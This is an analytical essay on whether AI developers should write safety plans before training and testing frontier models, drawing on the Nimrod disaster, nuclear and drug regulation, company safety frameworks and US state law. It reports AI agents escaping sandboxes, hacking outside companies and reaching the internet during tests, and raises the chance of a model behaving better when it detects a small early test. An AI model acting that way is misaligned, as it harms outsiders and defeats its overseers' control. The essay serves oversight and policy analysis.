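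Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases for a different reason. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that people who have to make a case for safety will start thinking like advocates, looking for reasons why the model is safe and putting less effort into finding reasons why it is not. He expects this effect to be worse at a company that would go ahead even without a good case, because its staff would be under pressure to make the case look respectable.

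Greenblatt would prefer that companies write risk reports instead. These would collect the significant evidence about current and near-future risk, whether it suggests that the risk is high or low. They would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees about the risks they see, and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. They would not have to conclude how large the risk is. He would be happy for a report to include a safety case, as long as the report also included criticism of it.

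He also presents the main counterargument fairly. Evidence about a new model will be limited, and the company controls much of it. If nobody has to argue for safety, people can conclude from limited evidence that "there's no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to continue. Requiring the company to argue for safety makes the same evidence sound like a reason to stop, because the company has failed to make its case.

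Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but he doubts that this would have much effect. He expects companies to write bad safety cases, and he doesn't think finding out that a case was bad would be enough to make anyone stop them. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, an essay he published in January 2025, suggests that a really good case might have to prove that the company will keep the total existential risk it causes over its lifetime below 0.25 per cent.

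For a pre-test plan, the counterargument seems stronger. Before the first test there is almost no evidence of danger from the model itself, so a rule of continuing until such evidence appears would approve nearly every run. Somebody also has to decide whether the run may start, and a report without a conclusion doesn't settle that. But Greenblatt's worry about advocacy applies fully to whoever writes the plan. OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to write the case against the run, which is a sensible response but doesn't change the company's incentives.

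His objection is a prediction about how people behave, and he offers no experiment to support it. However, something very like it happened in a well-documented disaster.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the organisational failures behind the accident and found that a recent safety case had declared the aircraft safe.

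According to the Review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod's safety case and a defence ministry team wrote the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

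Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Nimrod safety case had left 40 per cent of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew that it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

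Haddon-Cave found similar faults across the military. Authors gave trivial and catastrophic hazards the same attention, auditors checked that staff had followed the procedure without judging the argument, and the documents went unused. The fault most relevant to Greenblatt's complaint was that authors tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave called the safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft was safe, which is close to what Greenblatt wants from a risk report. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009). But Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the ministry reviewed the risk case method and rejected it.

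The Nimrod safety case is poor evidence against planning early, because work on it began decades after the aircraft was designed. Haddon-Cave agrees with two safety specialists at the University of York that reconstructing a safety case years after it should have been written, during design, does more harm than good. By then, a serious flaw means grounding or rebuilding a fleet, so everyone involved has a reason not to find one. An AI developer that finds a serious flaw before its first test may only have to change a sandbox.

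The lesson about who should write the plan carries over better. Haddon-Cave wanted the military to stop having outside consultants write its safety cases. At an AI developer, the engineers who build the sandboxes and respond to the alarms should write much of the plan, because they know things that a policy team does not. METR's demand for outside approval is compatible with this, as long as the outsiders review a plan that the developer's own staff wrote.

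Despite what he found, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. That is an expert's judgement after one thorough investigation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical proof.

### A case that grows with the system

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think Greenblatt has identified a real fault but blamed the wrong thing. AI researchers mostly treat a safety case as a document to write when a model is finished, to justify deploying it. Safety engineers start one at the beginning of development and keep working on it until the system is retired. A safety case written this way accumulates evidence about risks as they appear, much as Greenblatt wants a risk report to do.

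One argument for planning safety before a system exists compares AI with aviation. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests such as firing birds into them are only one of many steps. An AI developer that relies on final tests is in effect arguing that its model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. The developer could instead record the choices that made harm less likely and the reasons for them, such as which dangerous material it kept out of the training data.

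A pre-test plan would then be an early version of a longer case. The developer would mark each claim as supported, forecast or open, and fill the gaps as results came in. Feakins and colleagues would not want the plan to stand alone. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For instance, if a change in the training tasks makes a model more persistent, the people responsible for its sandbox need to know.

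*Attaching requirements to model releases* warns that if companies tie their safety processes to a model's release, staff may act as though the risk begins then, even if they know better. A safety case that starts earlier should make this mistake less likely.

Starting early only partly answers Greenblatt, because a company determined to go ahead can still produce a misleading document gradually. But it makes honest objections easier to act on. A researcher who questions a training task in the first month is asking for a few days' work, whereas raising the same doubt in the last week means asking the company to delay a product. Feakins and colleagues give an illustrative example of such a case for an AI model, but no developer has shown that the method works for a frontier model.

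### Nuclear reactors: permission in two steps

American nuclear regulation has long used a version of this approach. Under Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs it. It submits a preliminary safety analysis report for the permit and a final one for the licence.

The Commission can grant the permit while parts of the design are unfinished, but only if it finds that:

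- the company has described the proposed design and its main safety features;
- any missing information can reasonably wait, and the company will supply it in the final report;
- the company has identified the safety features that still need research, and has a research programme to settle the open questions;
- there is reasonable assurance that it will settle them before construction is due to end, and that the plant can operate at that site without undue risk.

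The permit allows building to start, but it does not count as approval of the safety of any design feature unless the company asks for that approval. The regulator has not yet agreed that the result will be safe to run.

An AI developer could copy most of this. Its early plan would list each open question, the experiment that should settle it, and the deadline for an answer. The developer would need one approval to start RL and a separate one to run the finished model on hacking tests.

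The technical comparison is much weaker. Engineers choose a reactor's parts and can calculate from the drawings how it should respond if a pump fails. Developers don't design a model's hacking ability and have no drawing that shows where it is. A reactor is also harmless until it is fuelled, so construction and operation are clearly separate. A model in RL training already acts on tasks while the developer is still building it, so the equivalent of the operating licence has to come much earlier.

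The two steps can also create pressure at the end, when a company has paid for a finished plant and wants to use it. Since 1989 the Commission has offered a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. A developer that has spent heavily on a training run will feel the same pressure, so it too should set its tests before the run, while it can still take the possibility of failing them seriously.

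### New drugs: the first test in people

Medicine is a closer comparison, because nobody can fully know what a new drug does to people until some people take it. Before testing a drug on people in the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. It contains results from laboratory and animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The company must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. First trials usually involve 20 to 80 people.

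FDA guidance from 2005 sets out a way to choose the first dose for healthy volunteers in a drug trial. Researchers take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, convert it to an equivalent dose for people, and divide by at least ten. For example, 62 milligrams per kilogram in rats corresponds to about 10 milligrams per kilogram in people, so the trial would start at 1 milligram per kilogram or less. An AI developer also has a forecast based on a different system, with a safety margin added.

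In March 2006, six volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412, at about one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six became critically ill, though they survived. The drug affected the human immune system in a way that the animal studies had not revealed, so even a very large safety margin did not protect them. The clinic had also dosed the volunteers within minutes of one another, before anyone could see how the first would react. Giving one person the drug and waiting would have protected the other five, even without a better prediction of the drug's effects.

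Drug companies test a drug on a few people before giving it to many, and an AI developer can likewise run a few agents and read the results before it starts a thousand. The developer can also switch off an agent, whereas a drug company cannot take back an injection. But volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risk, and the harm stays with them, while an agent can harm outsiders who never agreed, such as Hugging Face. An agent could also work out that it is in a small early test and behave better until the large one, which a drug cannot do.

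### Heart trials before and after registration

These licensing systems show that regulators can demand a plan before all the facts are known, but not how much difference the plan makes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides some numbers on the narrower question of what happens when researchers have to declare their main measure of success in advance.

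One study collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had not registered the earlier trials before publication, but all the later ones were in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that requires researchers to name their main outcome.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
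|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57 per cent) | 2 (8 per cent) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Kaplan and Irvin also checked some other explanations. About the same share of trials in both periods compared the drug with a placebo, so the later drugs were not just being tested against stronger treatments. Company support also can't easily explain the drop in favorable results, because companies had contributed funding or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.

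In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had not declared a main outcome in advance, they could have presented that benefit as the result, and these trials might have looked like successes.

The study still cannot show that registration caused the change. Other things changed around 2000, including ordinary heart care, which improved and left less room for a new drug to help. Registering a trial before publication is also a much weaker condition than registering it before it starts. The study's tables show that 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when the law creating the register was passed, so their researchers cannot have registered them at the outset.

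For AI developers, the comparison supports setting the criteria before a run: the limit on acceptable risk, the number of attempts that will stop the run, and what counts as an escape. A team that sets these afterwards can choose a measure on which the run went well, as the early heart researchers could with their trials. The comparison does not support a plan's forecasts, because registration did not help anyone predict whether a drug would work. Registration also depended on a register that outsiders could read. When a developer keeps its plan private, only its staff and any reviewers it admits can notice that the criteria have changed.

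## What have AI companies promised and done?

Companies publish their safety frameworks but keep most plans for individual runs private. So outsiders can compare successive versions of a framework and check them against what the company did when a rule applied. Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest records. Each published its first framework in 2023, has rewritten it since, and held back some of its work in 2026.

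### Anthropic's promise to stay one level ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. It sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and each level required stronger protections than the one below. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3. It also said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

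A model might "reach" ASL-3 when training gives it the dangerous ability, when a test reveals that ability, or when the company releases it. Obsolete reads the sentence as a ban on releasing an ASL-3 model until Anthropic had worked out ASL-4. But it also reports a stricter 2023 commitment to define ASL-4's capability thresholds, and the evaluations that would warn of them, before training any ASL-3 model. If the ban applied only to release, a model could go through months of reinforcement learning and evaluations before Anthropic had to write the ASL-4 rules.

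In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The policy then in force included broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning evaluations Anthropic had promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 the company had redefined its levels as sets of increasingly strict protections, and it no longer had to define each one ahead of time. Anthropic did not mention dropping the promise in the main list of policy versions on its website, but it discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

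Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It changed the rule seven months before releasing Opus 4 and published the change. It also had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it could say it had not yet "reached" that level. And it is hard to define the dangers of a model two steps ahead. But the promise was useful only because it set a deadline, which Anthropic removed before it arrived.

Anthropic kept other promises. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company confirmed by March 2025 that it had the executive risk council and in-house security team it had said it would set up. That month it also revised its thresholds. If a stress test showed that a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would start putting new protections in place before releasing it.

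Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The company no longer committed to pausing if it had no significant lead over a competitor. It replaced the pledge with safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Readers can learn more about the company's thinking from these than from the old rule, but the documents do not themselves stop training.

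Five months later, Anthropic had reason to stop some of its work anyway. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that the company went through 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It stopped these activities, in which a model might do harm before release, after the harm had happened.

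### A delay before pre-training

Anthropic's next step came at an earlier stage, before pre-training. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of the announcement. In it, Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. He added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

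A developer that delays pre-training can still change every later step, and it can set up protection for the weights before they exist. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, many of them from its RL and pre-training teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adding significant new algorithms to training, it was also checking whether they were safe and whether it could monitor the models that used them.

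Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited staff use of another while it continued testing. That limit on staff use comes close to METR's demand for tests before widespread internal use.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances its capabilities before using that model to help develop a more capable one. This gives researchers time to examine the model first. The fixed length makes this promise easier to check than most, at least for someone inside the company. But alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work belongs in those categories.

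Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, questions how outsiders could know that the delay had happened, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pre-training start, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The post also reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. It takes this as a sign that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic continued to release commercial models in the meantime.

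Amodei argues that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded, since the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. Tech Trenches points out, however, that index funds had to buy the shares that afternoon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers six weeks a step in the right direction but nowhere near enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

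Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. He describes the company's actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Anthropic has behaved more cautiously than its written policy requires, but until it formalises these steps, it can stop taking them without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's framework and its first Critical model

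OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The second version contained the rule on High and Critical models, but it also allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The Critical rule applied to no model for about sixteen months, until Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that test results from the preceding few days showed large gains in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after it formed them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

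The company acted quickly once it had the results, but the rule had done nothing for the tests that produced them.

On 18 August OpenAI announced broader measures. It had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it attacked and strengthened its own research systems, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

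The new requirements came much closer to a pre-test plan than anything in the framework. They extended monitoring to evaluations in which models use tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs that run model-written code needed stronger sandboxes, and engineers had to arrange the network so that one compromised component could not give access to the internet. Safety and alignment testing moved to the better-protected systems first. OpenAI said the cost and the delays to its research were great.

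OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had Critical cyber capability and set out the stronger safeguards the model needed. By 9 September, the company also required an alignment evaluation before staff could use Astra more widely, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not make safe, "as required per our preparedness framework".

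### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The August requirements did not prevent the escape of 20 September, which a configuration error made possible. OpenAI paused RL and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resumed both on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October.

During OpenAI's 11-day pause in training frontier models, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI reports that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. One flaw was in a data compression tool widely used outside OpenAI. The company fixed the problems it found, tightened its network security, and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down.

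Training then resumed without internet access. As evidence that this was safe enough, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they did from the monitors. That statement doesn't rule out a route that took some effort to exploit, or an easy one that set off an alarm. This standard is defensible for a system with several layers of protection, but people who heard only that training now ran offline might expect a stronger guarantee.

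No one outside OpenAI had confirmed all the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had themselves found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

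While training was paused, OpenAI also stopped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, the company did this on 28 September because its researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On 18 November, OpenAI still listed the model among those it was holding back. This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product for safety, since the model was finished and customers were expecting it. But the decision came too late to affect the model's training and tests.

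### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published frameworks too. METR's December 2025 survey checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of the weights and conditions for halting development. None of the nine deals with how to contain a model during testing.

Google DeepMind's framework, then in version 3.0, has all nine elements. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment, so the policy at least allows for the possibility that a model might cause harm by itself. Version 3.0 also extended the company's safety case reviews beyond public launches to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. The deadline for reviewing those models is now earlier,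 when staff start using them, but that is still after the first tests.

In its framework, Meta promises to stop developing a model if it finds that the model has reached the critical risk threshold and that Meta cannot reduce the risk. This promise applies only after someone has assessed the model. Meta's thresholds are also based on how much a model would help carry out particular cyber, chemical or biological attacks, so a model that gets out of a test and into another company's computers may not come close to reaching them.

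In August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had left the model with internet access. In September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a cybersecurity test. Google disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. There were also cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is hard to blame one developer's carelessness. All four companies had frameworks with thresholds, rules on when to run evaluations and conditions for halting development.

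xAI's framework lacked the last two, according to METR's survey. It does cover loss of control and, unusually, it relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. A number is easier to check than a word like "severe". But the document introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", and a company that has only said what it may do cannot break its word.

### Scoring the promises

METR recorded which elements each framework contained. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from December 2025, they scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, giving a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

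The study divides the criteria into four areas. For each area, this table shows the median company's score and the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | What the company should do | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Find known and unknown risks, and work out how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
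| Risk analysis and evaluation | Decide how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choose safeguards in advance and check that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Settle who decides, who checks and who can object | 20% | 75% |

The widest gap is in governance. Only Anthropic described the position of risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. This gap is hard to excuse because a company can appoint a risk officer now, even though it may not know how to measure the risk of a model that does not exist yet.

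Companies got some of their lowest marks for the things a pre-test plan needs most. Most scored near zero on searching for risks they had not already thought of. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used terms like "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards without anyone breaking a rule.

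The totals need some caution. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring study, so the companies are marked against a standard they did not agree to. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They scored written commitments, and a company can do more or less than it has written down. All the scores predate the events of 2026, including version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The company that scored highest was among those whose models later broke into somebody else's systems, which the scores gave no reason to expect.

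### Did the rules bind?

OpenAI set the Critical rule before it had a model to which the rule applied. When one arrived in 2026, the company slowed down and named the rule as the reason, which could be read as a sign that written rules finally worked. The year's events could also mean that companies keep a rule until it becomes burdensome and then rewrite it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold.

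What each company stopped, why, and what would let it continue are useful evidence here.

| Work held back in 2026 | The company's reason | What had to happen before it continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release, two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be Critical | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run, until 28 August | The same | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
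| OpenAI: RL and internal use of frontier models, 20 September to 1 October | A model had reached the internet | Repairs after the company attacked its own systems |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model, November to January | A new, higher standard of security and alignment | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

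Only the August measures are clearly linked to an earlier rule, and OpenAI has explained even those in more than one way. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Elsewhere, it says it made the RL pause after the Hugging Face incident to honour a more general commitment to respond whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. A company that had just broken into another firm's servers would probably have paused some work even if its framework hadn't required it.

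OpenAI also applied the rule loosely. The framework required it to announce the Critical standard before training continued, but it let some Astra training continue without doing so. Letting the better-protected work go on may well have been right, but OpenAI was deciding how much to stop when the framework was supposed to have settled that in advance.

A better test of a rule would come when there has been no recent disaster and a competitor is close behind. The two nearest examples are both from Anthropic. Its promise about ASL-4 would have come due in May 2025, but the company had already removed it. In November 2026 it delayed a model, although no incident had prompted the delay and its policy no longer contained a firm pledge to pause. Two decisions at one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that the judgement of the people in charge mattered more than the written policy.

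A change to a safety plan can strengthen or weaken it. OpenAI's August 2026 additions were stricter than its existing rules and closed the gap that had left the July evaluations without monitors. Anthropic's changes of October 2024 and February 2026 removed obligations. The SaferAI researchers found other commitments that had grown weaker without a clear explanation, and they recommend a log of every change and the reasons for it. Without a log, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because it was no longer willing to follow the old one.

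Written rules still did some good in 2026. Because the Critical threshold was public, OpenAI had to say in August whether Astra might have crossed it, and customers, journalists and its own staff could ask what it planned to do. OpenAI could more easily have kept quiet about an unwritten worry. This effect depends on people paying attention, and it is weaker than the word "commitment" suggests.

David Robinson, a former safety writer at OpenAI, argues that rules fail without a safety culture. On 27 June the alarm worked, but staff let the run continue. That supports his argument, as does the dismissed researchers' account of colleagues afraid to speak openly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

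The difficulty with Robinson's argument is that outsiders can't inspect a company's culture, and any company can claim to have a good one. Some rules also depend less on culture than others. A job that stops automatically when nobody answers an alert will stop even if employees are tired or afraid of their managers. Culture matters most when a rule tells people to stop if a risk is "unacceptable", or to continue once they are "satisfied", and most of the promises companies have made so far are of that kind.

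## What does the law require, and when?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. A developer could obey all of them without writing a safety plan before testing, because they mostly require a standing policy, periodic summaries for officials and a report at release. A 2024 California bill came closest to requiring such a plan, but it never became law.

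### The bill that started before training

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by the state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had duties before it began training such a model. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that would:

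- specify protections against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
- describe how the developer would test for that risk, and how the tests would allow for later changes to the model;
- state the conditions for a full shutdown;
- explain how the developer could change the protocol.

The requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had met them. Senior staff had to make sure employees followed the protocol. The state's Attorney General could see the whole document, and the public would get a copy without trade secrets, other confidential information or anything that endangered public safety.

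The protocol contained most of a pre-test plan and was due before pre-training. The bill also banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". The protocol would have covered a hacking evaluation like OpenAI's in July 2026, but the ban probably would not have.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be penalised up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could be up to $100 million. If a developer had no protocol but endangered nobody, the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply but could not seek this penalty.

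### The objection to so early a duty

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

This is partly an objection to timing. Before training, a regulator can know how big a model will be, but not who will use it or for what, so a duty that starts then has to depend on something like size. Such a duty also requires developers to plan tests for abilities that nobody has seen yet.

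Supporters of the bill doubted that companies would take enough care on their own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis of the bill with an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees. They wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special forms of corporate governance would not change this.

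Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for imposing duties early, though he was writing about early duties in general. People often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Belfield considers it untenable to wait that long when the model could do serious harm or be stolen. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but a regulator can know it early enough to act.

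The events of 2026 support Belfield on this. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law based on how customers use a model would have had nothing to regulate. The bill also handled the prediction problem sensibly by requiring reasonable care and a testing procedure instead of a forecast. Newsom's worry about false security has held up better, since OpenAI had an incident response plan in June 2026 and its staff still let the run continue.

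### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The result was Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) classifies a company as a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security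 of unreleased weights, incident response and catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law does not set a stage of development by which the framework must be ready. A company already covered by the law must have a framework at all times, so it will have one before it first tests its next model. But the framework does not have to mention that model, the machines it will run on or the conditions for stopping a test. It must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", which is the closest the law comes to setting a checkpoint. The law defines neither "extensively" nor "internal use", so it is unclear whether 1,200 agents working on a hacking test would count.

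The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give a model to an outside testing firm without triggering the duties that come with release, although Meta's Muse hacked another company during such a test.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report can be part of a system card, and it summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

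State officials receive some information earlier. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Under most parts of that definition, an incident counts only if it involves such a catastrophe, a death or an injury. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. Running code on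 another company's servers without hurting anyone does not clearly meet the definition.

The law is more useful against companies that quietly weaken their promises. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This partly provides the log of changes that SaferAI's researchers wanted. The law also protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report it.

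Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company first counts as large, so the public embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

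Under the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Officials can use it to contact the company about a dangerous model, but it includes nothing about how the company will test the model.

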